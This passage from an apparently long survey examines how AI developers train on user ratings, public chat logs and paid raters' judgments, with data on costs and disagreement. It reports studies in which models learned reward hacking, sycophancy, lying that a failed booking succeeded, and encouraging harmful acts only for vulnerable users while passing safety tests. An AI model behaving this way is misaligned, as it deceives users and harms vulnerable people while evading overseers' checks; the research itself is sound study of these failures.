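loss = −[s × log(p) + (1 − s) × log(1 − p)]

Here p is the predicted chance of the reaction, and s is 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. Suppose the model predicts a 20% chance of a thumbs-up. If the user gives one, the loss is −log(0.2), or about 1.61 using natural logarithms. If not, the loss is −log(0.8), or about 0.22. The less likely outcome causes a larger correction. Over many examples, the loss is lowest when the predicted chances match how often users react. The loss is the same whether a user disliked an answer or liked it but didn't rate it, since s is 0 in both cases.

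The team kept only the predicted chances that a user would continue the chat and that they would give a thumbs-up, because these performed most consistently. In a small study, both agreed well with the team's main reward model, trained on annotators' choices between answers. That agreement suggests the predictions capture something real about answer quality, but it also limits how much they can add to the annotators' judgments.

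Nie and colleagues found four biases that made even these two predictions unsuitable as direct rewards:

- Users tended to skip a clarifying question and give their thumbs-up to the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. This is the opposite of the bias that taught Cursor's Composer to ask too many.
- Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
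- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor could therefore do well by recognising the topic without judging the answer.
- A user who was already happy might reward the latest answer for something the model had said earlier.

The team instead used the predictions to help select training examples. For each prompt, a model wrote several answers, and the team ranked them mainly by the annotator-based reward, with the predicted chances of continuing and of a thumbs-up as additional scores. It kept the top answer only if its score passed a threshold, then trained the next version to imitate the kept answers. A biased prediction can then only favour one of a few answers already written, whereas reinforcement learning would keep pushing the model towards whatever raised the prediction, as happened with the goodbyes.

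Meta tested each new version against the current one on live users for seven days. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased both breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the characters, and depth, the amount of use among those who used them at all. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. These figures do not show how much the user signals contributed, because annotators' preferences supplied the main reward and the paper does not compare versions with and without the signals. Other changes clearly helped too, such as letting users ask a character for images, which increased breadth by 1.7%.

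The exception was version 12, which left breadth almost unchanged and reduced depth by 2.9%. A reward model trained on conversations with the public scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. The team concluded that version 12 had learned to exploit errors in the first reward model. It now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two reward models' win rates, as a warning.

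The paper gives stronger evidence for the value of recent data. The team trained two copies of a model by reinforcement learning, one on prompts from the latest version's users and the other on prompts from users of earlier versions. The copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Annotators' judgments also went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on data up to September 23, 2024 correctly predicted 72.5% of choices in its newest batch but only 57.2% in the batch of October 18, where guessing would give 50%. After the team added the October batch to the training data, accuracy on that batch rose to 72.1%. However, neither result measures the value of users' ratings, because the first concerns users' prompts and the second concerns paid annotators' judgments.

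Nie and colleagues call the effective use of user signals in reinforcement learning an open research question. Their goal raises a separate problem, because breadth and depth increase whether someone enjoys talking to a character or has become dependent on it.

### When approval rewards manipulation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested how far a model might go to win users' approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They had language models play the users and give positive or negative feedback, then trained a small Llama 3 model on that feedback over several rounds. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the scenarios.

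In one scenario, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The model learned to encourage the users who rewarded encouragement, even when they made up only 2% of users, and gave the rest appropriate advice.

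To see why so few users are enough, suppose that 98 of 100 users give +1 for careful advice and −1 for encouragement, and the other two, who are vulnerable, do the reverse. A model earns a total of 96 by giving everyone careful advice and −96 by encouraging everyone. If it can tell the two groups apart, it earns 100 by encouraging only the two vulnerable users. The average rating rises only from 0.96 to 1, and the other 98 users see nothing wrong.

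Common safeguards worked only partly. The researchers added ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total in some runs, but this did little to reduce the harmful advice, and it made the problem harder to detect by improving the model's scores on safety tests. They then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

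The main weakness of this work is that its users were simulated. The researchers wrote the rules by which some users rewarded harmful answers, and described the vulnerable users in the therapy scenario as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. They report that the targeting also occurred without these descriptions of vulnerability, and argue that the 2% figure matters because even a few real people who respond this way could be enough to cause it. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, published around the same time, in which training on human annotators' judgments led models to mislead the annotators about facts and code.

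Later evidence from real users is less extreme. The GPT-4o update and Meta's use of Love reactions led to flattery and false cheerfulness, but neither company reported a model that singled out vulnerable people. This is only weak reassurance because both companies relied on average scores, which are poor at detecting such targeting.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that users approve of harmful answers. They searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases where the model might distort someone's beliefs, or make value judgments or important personal decisions for them. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, the potential to distort a user's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received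 thumbs-up ratings more often than average.

The study was observational, so it does not show that training on the ratings would make a model more harmful. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Still, the result supports one of the assumptions behind the simulations. As with accepted code, users may give a high rating before they know an answer's consequences. In about 50 cases, people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, to recipients such as partners or relatives, and many later expressed regret. A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would not have recorded that regret. Sharma and colleagues found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the riskier answer higher, so the problem is not limited to thumbs ratings.

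### Ratings as alarms

A developer can avoid some of these problems by using ratings to find faults, without rewarding the model for them. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong. A training program that receives only the rating can't judge whether the user was right, but staff can do so by reading the conversation.

Before releasing a new version of a model, a company can also use predicted ratings to check whether users would like it less. Han and colleagues ran ten versions of Meta's model on the same 10,000 prompts and compared the average predicted chance of a Love reaction with the change in actual reactions during live tests. The correlation was 0.95. But the team had not trained any of the ten versions to win Love reactions. Once a model trains on the prediction, a high score may only mean that it has learned to say goodbye, and the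 team advises combining the score with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

An alarm based on approval would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because users in the A/B test approved of it. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it will block a release over testers' concerns even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and comment on them directly.

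Companies can train on user ratings while limiting their influence. With a Love weight of 0.1, Han and colleagues found a moderate gain, a small loss of helpfulness and none of the repeated goodbyes. They also suggest rewarding Love reactions only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness. In the example of the user who wants to quit a job, a minimum primary score of 0.7 would rule out the flattering answer at any Love weight. This safeguard is only as reliable as the primary score. In both of Meta's projects, that score came from trained annotators, whom the company still needed even though millions of users could rate answers for free.

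## What users' replies in public chat logs teach a model

Most chat users never rate an answer, but many reply to it. AI companies hold most of these replies, so researchers elsewhere rely on a few public collections of chats. Studies of these collections since 2024 have found that a model can learn from users' replies, even when the users were replying to a different company's model. However, most of the gains so far are small, and researchers disagree about how much of this feedback is too noisy to use.

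### How WildChat and ShareLM gathered their chats

The best-known collection, WildChat, was built by offering people free use of chatbots in exchange for their data. In April 2023, researchers from Cornell University, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and two other universities put two chatbots on the Hugging Face website, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) explain in *WildChat* that users needed no account, but before typing anything they had to agree to the collection, use and sharing of their data, then confirm a second message. The first full release held about 1.04 million conversations from some 205,000 IP addresses.

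This consent was much clearer than a default setting. A Copilot user can supply training data without knowing it, whereas a WildChat user had to agree twice and got free access to a leading model in return. But users could agree only for themselves, not for a colleague whose email they pasted in. The team used automatic tools to remove names, phone numbers and similar details in ten languages. It also replaced each internet address with a hash, a code that is always the same for the same address. Two chats with the same hash therefore probably came from the same person, which could help someone identify the author of an otherwise anonymous chat.

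Ai2 first released WildChat under its own ImpACT licences, which restrict some harmful uses. Ai2 later switched to the Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-By), which *WildFeedback* (2024) lists for the original million chats and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) lists for a later version with 4.8 million. ODC-By lets anyone copy and change the database and use it commercially if they credit the source, so a company can train a product on it. The licence covers rights in the database as a whole, not in each text, so if a user pasted in somebody else's short story, it does not give anyone permission to republish the story.

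ShareLM combines existing open collections of chats. Its browser extension also lets volunteers add conversations from services they already use, rate them, and delete any they want to keep private before the extension uploads them. Collecting chats this way avoids the cost of running a chatbot, but it depends on people who will share their chats without pay. ShareLM can pass on only the permissions it received, so anyone who reuses it has to check the licence of each part.

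### Finding the feedback in a message

A chat log does not mark which messages are feedback. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024), a paper by ShareLM's creators, proposes a way to find them. It defines five kinds of feedback: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and correcting it, pointing out an error without correcting it, asking for clarification, and praising the answer.

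One of the three examined 300 chats from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a public voting site, and included only chats in which the user had replied at least once. After offensive and non-English chats were removed, 223 remained, and 77 of them contained feedback. The paper puts this at up to about 30% of chats, although 77 out of 223 is closer to 35%. It calls the feedback explicit because the user's words refer directly to the answer, but nobody had asked the users for it. Feedback would appear in a much smaller share of the whole collection, because only about a third of its million chats went beyond one question and one answer.

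Complaints were far more common than praise, which made up only 9 of the 101 pieces of feedback. Users have more to gain from correcting a chatbot than from thanking it, because a correction may get them a better answer.

To search the whole collection, the researchers prompted an open model, Mixtral, with a description of the five kinds of feedback to copy out and label each piece. A program then discarded any quotation that did not appear in the user's messages. On the chats the researchers had labelled by hand, Mixtral returned 134 pieces, of which 58 (43%) were correct, and it found 58% of the feedback. Some of its mistakes were debatable. After a chatbot had described how it worked, one user asked whether they could build it on their own computer. Mixtral labelled this a request for clarification, but the annotator considered it a new question. The method extracted about 174,000 pieces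 from the full collection. If the error rate was the same there, a person would also have marked about 75,000 of them as feedback.

Other researchers have counted far more feedback by labelling more broadly. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message in 34 WildChat conversations and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and nearly all the later ones. WildChat users often worked on a text over many turns, and a request to shorten a draft can be either a complaint or the next step. Even people find such messages hard to classify. *WildFeedback* reports a kappa of 0.54 between human annotators judging whether users were dissatisfied, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

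Don-Yehiya and colleagues also trained three models on about 8,400 praised answers. A human annotator preferred the trained version to the original in 69% to 82% of comparisons. But the originals had only been pretrained, so they were poor at conversation, and training on almost any reasonable answers might have helped as much.

### Turning a reply into a training signal

Reducing a user's reply to a label such as "negative" discards most of what the user wrote. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) that uses the whole message. Chatbots can often fix an answer once a user complains, but they normally do no better in the next conversation. SDPO trains the model to respond from the start as it would have after reading the complaint.

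In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer with YES or NO. The model replies, "YES, water is wet." The user objects: "I said YES or NO only." SDPO then works in four steps:

1. It takes the model's answer as it stands and records the probability that the model gave to each token when it had seen only the question.
2. It adds the user's objection to the prompt, with a note that this is a future message that should guide the answer, and has the same model score the same tokens again. The model does not write a new answer.
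3. It compares the two probabilities for each token.
4. It adjusts the weights to make tokens that gained probability more likely in future, and tokens that lost probability less likely, when the model sees the question alone.

The comparison in the third step is a log-ratio:

signal for a token = log [ P(token | question, user's reply, earlier tokens) / P(token | question, earlier tokens) ]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model originally gave "YES" a probability of 0.50 and the comma after it 0.60. With the objection in its context, it gives "YES" 0.55 and the comma 0.03. The signal for "YES" is log(0.55/0.50), or about +0.1, and the signal for the comma is log(0.03/0.60), or about −3.0. Training therefore barely changes the probability of the answer but strongly reduces the probability that the model continues after it.

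SDPO therefore gives every token its own signal, whereas Cursor's Tab model receives a single reward for a whole suggestion. SDPO also needs no reward model, human labels or stronger model to write corrections. When a user's reply is unrelated to the answer, the two sets of probabilities should be nearly the same. In one test, the user asked for an email to a teammate and then for the product of two numbers, and the signals for the email were close to zero.

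Kleine Buening and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the method to work. They assume that users choose replies according to how much they stand to gain from them, and that the model revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Under these assumptions, the log-ratio for the whole answer, averaged over possible replies, equals the user's own reward for the answer minus a correction term. Neither assumption is realistic, as the researchers acknowledge. Even if both held, the method would risk encouraging sycophancy, just as rewarding thumbs-up ratings does.

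### Training on replies to another company's model

The team trained four open models on 14,000 conversations from a part of WildChat that *WildFeedback* had selected for signs of feedback. These conversations supplied about 50,000 replies. The table shows scores before and after training for the 8-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

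| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0: general requests, AI judge | 49.3 → 51.9 | 37.9 → 46.1 |
| IFEval: instructions that a program can check | 83.9 → 85.0 | 81.9 → 83.2 |
| ArenaHard: hard prompts in maths and coding, AI judge | 14.0 → 15.5 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| ArenaHard: creative writing, AI judge | 13.7 → 16.2 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro: knowledge and reasoning questions | 62.5 → 63.3 | 58.1 → 58.0 |

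The larger model improved on every test. The smaller one gained most on general requests but got worse on hard prompts, perhaps because it was less able to work out what a complaint implied. Two versions of Ai2's Olmo 3 improved slightly or stayed the same. Many of these changes are small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so Qwen3-8B's gain of 1.1 points means it followed the instructions in about six more of them.

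Selecting the conversations also mattered. When the team trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead, it gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval, down from 2.6, and its score on hard prompts fell below its starting level, to 13.4.

The users in these conversations were talking to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but their replies improved Qwen and Olmo models, which two other developers released years later. The benefit came from information in the replies, not from copying OpenAI's answers. When the team trained Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers, its AlpacaEval score halved, from 37.9 to 18.9.

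This is some of the best public evidence that feedback could be worth reselling. A buyer with a different model would get nothing from replies that helped only the model that prompted them. A written correction seems to transfer better between models than a click does, because part of it restates what the user asked for. For example, "I said YES or NO only" is useful for any model that tends to add an explanation, while a thumbs-down applies only to the answer that received it.

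But the experiment does not show what a buyer should pay for these replies. Kleine Buening and colleagues did not compare them with the same number of replies to Qwen's own answers, which might have helped much more. They describe training on another model's answers as a biased approximation of their method. Cursor makes the effort to collect fresh reactions every few hours, which suggests that it sees a large difference. Some feedback is also of little use to a buyer. In a separate test with simulated users, SDPO quickly adapted a model to one person's preferred style, but a buyer has no use for knowing that a particular stranger likes short, casual answers.

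A buyer would also need the original answers, because SDPO scores each token of the answer the user complained about. So, as with Cursor's logs, a seller could not get around a competing-model clause by deleting the other company's outputs and selling only the users' replies.

### Too noisy, or badly judged?

Liu and colleagues doubted in 2025 that such replies were a reliable training signal. They took WildChat prompts whose first answers had drawn complaints and used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than those in most of the chats, to write two sets of new answers. For one set, the model was given the complaint, and for the other, only the original prompt. They then trained small models on each set.

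A Mistral model scored 6.32 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, after training on answers that took account of users' complaints. It scored 5.77 after training on answers written without them. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, using the complaints lowered the score from 51.7 to 31.8. Training on new answers to random prompts, whether or not anyone had complained, did best there at 56.2. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows the requests less closely.

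They also found that prompts whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than average. Reading these prompts showed that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an inappropriate request. In the chats from the voting site, many of the praised answers were responses to attempts to get the model to break its safety rules. Training a model to produce more of what users praised would weaken those rules.

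Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argued in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026) that the feedback was good and the judges were at fault. They extracted 1,000 complaints from chats in ShareLM and had two models revise each answer with and without the complaint. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision resolved the complaint. The larger reviser, Gemini 3 Flash, resolved 70% of complaints without seeing them and 89% when it saw them. The smaller one, Qwen3-8B, resolved 26% without seeing them and 53% when it saw them.

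The same judge then compared pairs of revisions without seeing the complaint, as in a typical benchmark, and preferred the versions written without it. In some pairs, only the version written with the complaint had resolved it, so that version should have won. The judge chose it in 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The researchers' explanation is that a model that misses a fault when revising an answer is also likely to miss it when judging, and then prefers whichever version is better written. If they are right, ordinary AI judges undervalue feedback when it adds information that models lack.

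The evidence from real chats is weaker than it appears from these figures. The first measure counts a revision as successful if it did what the user asked, and only one of the two revisers had seen the user's request. If a user wrongly insists that a date is 1914, a revision that changes the correct date to 1914 counts as successful. The measure also agreed poorly with human annotators on real chats, with a kappa of 0.24. For example, if the two would agree on 60% of cases by chance, that kappa means they agreed on about 70%.

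This weakness also affects the second finding, because the researchers used the first measure to decide which revision should have won. The judge may have been right to reject the revision in some of its apparent failures. Their experiment with planted errors is more convincing, because they had a model introduce a fault into good answers, for instance by reversing cause and effect, and so knew what a correct revision had to fix. Agreement with annotators was strong, with a kappa of 0.81. The complaint raised the larger reviser's success rate from 86% to 96%. When only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the fault, the judge chose it 55% of the time. The blind spot therefore seems real, but the 34% figure probably exaggerates it.

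Before the test, the researchers also filtered the real complaints, keeping only the 47.9% that a model judged should change the answer for everyone who asked the same question. For example, they removed a complaint from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then said that it should be vegan. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of the model's decisions. Liu and colleagues did not apply this filter, which may explain some of the noise they found.

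The two results are compatible, because a complaint can help a model repair the answer it refers to and still be poor training data for other conversations. The 2026 experiment tested only repairs and trained no models. For training, the best evidence that does not depend on an AI judge is SDPO's score on IFEval, where a program checks the answers. All four models improved, but by only 0.2 to 1.3 points.

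### Sorting lessons from preferences

If much of the noise comes from personal requests, a developer can try to separate them before training. In their August 2026 paper *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues split each reply into parts and sort the parts into three groups. The first group contains requirements that every good answer to the original request would have to meet, such as a factual correction. The second contains personal requests that a good answer could leave unmet, such as a request for a cooking analogy. The third contains parts that give no information about the first answer, such as a sudden request for a poem on another subject. In the real feedback they used, which also came from WildChat, Qwen3-8B put about 19% of the parts in the first group, 43% in the second and 38% in the third.

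Their system, SLIFT, trains the model's default behaviour only on the first group, using a version of SDPO. A second component, trained on the optional requests, reads each draft answer and either leaves it alone or suggests a change. With simulated users, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while SDPO raised it to 49.6. SLIFT raised Ministral 3's score from 49.8 to 53.2, while SDPO slightly lowered it. With real feedback, SLIFT improved Ministral 3 by 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval. Without training examples of answers that needed no change, the IFEval score fell from 69.7 to 57.6.

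The paper also gives a reason to distrust studies that use models to simulate users. An AI annotator rated feedback as fully usable if it was relevant, identified a problem, was specific and could be acted on. Simulated users gave such feedback in 97.0% of tasks, and real users in 50.4%. The gap was almost as large when the kinds of task were matched.

### When users thank a model for failing

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) tested what happens when a model keeps learning from reactions for weeks. Each day a very small version of Qwen3 attempted 30 purchases in a simulated shop, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge accepted as successful. When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's test score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

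The simulated customers' politeness badly damaged training when the judge saw only their reactions. In one case, the model had bought nothing, and the customer wrote, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The judge gave this its highest score, and the failed attempt became a training example. Three of five runs with this judge collapsed to scores of 3 or less after the first night. Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. With this judge, four of five runs came close to the ideal result for two weeks, but their scores fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. The runs still produced mostly correct lessons, but only about two a day.

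A second test used customers who could not see whether the agent had done the job, because the result was in a company database. The customers were sincere, and the judge interpreted their replies correctly. Even so, in 80% of the conversations the judge accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. After training on the accepted conversations, the larger of the two models completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Feedback was not the only cause of the drop, since the same model fell to 13% when it trained on true successes, most of which came from one kind of task.

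These were tiny models with simulated users, and success in the shop mostly meant learning to complete a purchase at all. A larger model that learns from thousands of people would be harder to harm with one bad example. But a model of any size is limited by what its users know, whether it learns from their replies, their ratings or the code they accept. Programmers are often better judges than these customers because they have to make the code work. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent trained a code-completion model on the code its users eventually kept, and the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

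### The case for a public pool of feedback

Some of these researchers want a shared pool of feedback that anyone can use. *The Future of Open Human Feedback* (2025), by Don-Yehiya and many co-authors, proposes that users improve specialised models they care about, with their feedback also going into the pool. The SDPO results strengthen this proposal because they suggest that one set of replies can improve models from several developers. A university and a start-up could use the pool at the same time, since using the data does not use it up. Outsiders could also test claims about the value of feedback, which they now have to take on trust from the companies that own the data.

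Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that few open collections of chats exist because researchers had no good way to learn from them. If so, better methods should encourage more collections, though several other obstacles would remain.

Public chat logs cost money to collect. WildChat attracted users by paying for their access to OpenAI's models, and the team suspended its GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023 for budget reasons. A company with a popular product gets replies at almost no extra cost. Public data also becomes outdated, and Liu and colleagues say they could not find logs for newer models. As people give agents longer jobs, the logs will contain more private files and fewer people will be able to share them.

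Privacy is a harder problem, because nobody can recall a public dataset once others have copied it. *Trust No Bot* (2024) studied the personal information that people disclose in WildChat, and notes that WildChat's collection method may have encouraged sensitive or forbidden uses. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), researchers alerted WildChat's creators to additional information in the data, and the creators took steps to remove it. Users who later regret taking part have little recourse, because they had no accounts and would find it hard to prove which chats were theirs.

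Volunteers and people who want free access also differ from other users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that WildChat may have drawn people with lower incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned and people who wanted explicit content. It also cites evidence that heavy users dominate the data. Automatic filters flagged over 10% of users' messages as toxic, and most of those were sexual. A model that learned mainly from these users would adapt to their tastes.

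An open pool would also be easy to manipulate. The 4.8-million-chat version of WildChat has huge traffic spikes in its later months, which *Adopt ≠ Adapt* links to activity that was not really conversation. Someone who wanted models to recommend a product could submit thousands of complaints about answers that left it out. SDPO has no way to distinguish these from honest complaints, so it would learn from both equally.

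Under the ODC-By licence, the largest AI companies can train on the pool while keeping their own users' feedback private. A licence that required them to share in return might prevent this, but it would also discourage smaller companies that need to keep customers' data confidential. Contributors, meanwhile, would personally gain as little as Copilot users would from opting in.

A small set of chats with more information about each one might be more useful than another million chats. The experiments suggest it would help to record whether the user could check the result, whether a later test confirmed it, and whether a request was a correction or a personal preference. Volunteers could supply some of this when they upload a chat, but that would mean asking them a few more questions, which many would skip.

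## Feedback bought from raters and experts

AI developers also pay people to judge their models' answers, often through vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit the raters, supervise them and deliver the results. A paid rater can spend an hour checking one answer against written instructions, which few chat users would do for free. Because this feedback is bought and sold, its price is some of the best public evidence on whether feedback is scarce.

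### What the vendors sell

The simplest form of paid feedback is a comparison between two answers. Raters also score single answers, correct bad ones and explain what was wrong. Nieman Lab interviewed a freelancer on Scale's Outlier platform who reviewed anonymised chats from products such as Meta AI and ChatGPT. She scored the replies with a rubric, or scoring guide. For a cover letter, for example, she checked that it used the experience named in the job description, was grammatical and had a suitable tone.

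Vendors increasingly hire professionals to write rubrics. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", explains that a program can check whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write down in detail what counts as good work. Contrary Research lists rubrics among Mercor's products, along with the simulated environments that developers use for reinforcement learning.

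Suppose a rubric for a cover letter gives 5 points for using the applicant's relevant experience, 4 for inventing no qualifications and 1 for fitting on one page. A letter that invents a degree but meets the other two criteria scores 6 out of 10. Another model can apply the same rubric to thousands of new letters, so a rubric stays useful for longer than a comparison of two particular answers.

### From instructions to delivery

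A laboratory must first find a vendor willing to take the job. Lambert writes that vendors favour customers with large budgets or famous names, and often discount the first batches to win repeat business. Some have failed to deliver what they sold until the customer threatened legal action. After signing a contract, the two companies agree on instructions that cover priorities and awkward cases. OpenAI published the instructions it used for InstructGPT, a 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT.

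The vendor then recruits workers. 凤凰网 describes how Mercor recruited Katya, a content marketer who had lost her work to AI. She first reached Mercor's site through a LinkedIn post offering at least $45 an hour for copywriting, but closed the page because it looked suspicious. A few weeks later, still out of work, she received a message inviting her to apply to Mercor and did the webcam interview with an AI voice called Melvin. Weeks after that, Mercor offered her a job on condition that she sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

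Katya joined several hundred people on a project already under way. They invented questions that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, then listed the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. The managers referred only to "the client", so she never learned whose model she was helping to train. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later.

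The laboratory receives the data in weekly batches. Lambert puts a small contract at about $500,000. The first weeks are partly for calibration, and the laboratory discards more of the early data because of quality problems. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. A laboratory that is not ready may pay for judgments of answers from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model.

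### What raters earn and what laboratories pay

An Outlier rater whom Nieman Lab interviewed in 2025 made $17 to $20 an hour on most projects. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports much lower estimates from three other Outlier workers, who counted their unpaid time on the platform: about $4 an hour for one in Portugal, under $5 for one in the United States and $7 for one in Germany. All three estimates are below the local minimum wage.

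Experts can earn far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for some physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. More typical offers are lower. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives the median rate that each recruitment platform advertised on December 4, 2026. The table shows the highest and lowest of these medians in four fields, across all countries.

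| Field | Highest platform median, per hour | Lowest platform median, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Laboratories pay more than workers receive. Sacra's *Mercor* estimates that contractors get 60% to 70% of what Mercor's customers spend, and that they earn more than $85 an hour on average. At those rates, a laboratory pays between $121 and $142 for an hour of work that earns the contractor $85.

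A high hourly rate also does not guarantee a good income. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each a day, or just over an hour and a half of work at $85 an hour.

The price of a single judgment depends on how long it takes. A general rater paid $18.50 an hour who spends ten minutes on a chat earns about $3. A doctor paid $180 an hour who spends half an hour on a medical answer earns $90. If the vendor takes a third of the price, the laboratory would pay about $4.60 for the first judgment and $135 for the second. The times are invented, but the example shows why laboratories would want to use experts only where general raters cannot judge the answer.

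The vendors have grown quickly on this spending. Sacra's *Scale AI* puts that company's 2024 revenue at $950 million, and Sacra puts Surge's at $1.2 billion, mostly from about 12 laboratories. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of it came from developers of foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT. These gross figures include the money Mercor passes on to contractors.

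### Scarce people, difficult tasks or haste

Some of the high prices reflect what professionals earn elsewhere. The median US lawyer earned about $73 an hour in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the median software developer about $64. The best-paying platform's median rate for legal work is roughly twice the lawyer's wage, but freelancers get no paid leave or guaranteed hours, so they need a higher rate to be equally well off. The $400 offer is harder to explain this way and probably reflects a shortage of available specialists in one narrow field.

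The gaps between platforms suggest that the difficulty of the task matters too. For jobs in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the median advertised rate was $300 an hour at Surge and $24 at Volga Partners. Advertised rates don't prove that anyone accepted them, but a platform could hardly recruit rare specialists at $24. Rates for red teaming also varied, with a median of $150 an hour at AfterQuery and $50 at Mercor. Peter McIntyre warned that the number of top experts in this field is limited. That may well be true, but vendors apparently think other people can do much of the work.

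Laboratories' haste also raises costs, because a vendor that can assemble hundreds of people at short notice can charge for that speed. Sacra's *Mercor Revenue Linked to Training Cycles* describes how a laboratory starting a new project may suddenly need thousands of doctors, lawyers or PhDs, then drop them when its priorities change. Days after Katya lost her first project, Mercor offered her another, with a training call 45 minutes after she signed the contract, on a Sunday evening.

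Vendors seem to be keeping more of this money. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026 (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, summarising reporting by The Information). Mercor expects it to reach 56% by 2030. If experts were the main bottleneck, they would probably be getting a larger share. The rise could also come from new products that need less labour, but it fits Lambert's view that vendors are limited by their ability to organise people.

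General raters have even less bargaining power. In late 2025, Mercor ended a project for Meta that employed about 5,000 people at $21 an hour, and offered them similar work at $16.

The sums are also small beside what laboratories spend on computing. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) cites a Time estimate that each major laboratory spends about $1 billion a year on human data. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX more than that every month for processors. Laboratories might buy more human data if good raters were easier to find, but they may also see less benefit in doing so. In an article recommended on Longreads, the journalist Josh Dzieza argues that each gig will last only until models can mimic the skill. On that view, laboratories will keep needing experts, but different ones as models improve.

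### How often raters disagree

Paid raters disagree on a large share of comparisons. OpenAI reported in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT that its contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Anthropic's researchers reported the same year that they agreed with their crowd workers on only about 63% of comparisons, when choosing at random would produce 50% agreement.

The 73% figure allows a rough estimate of how often a rater is wrong. Suppose that one of the two answers really is better, and that each rater independently picks it with probability q. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

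q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73

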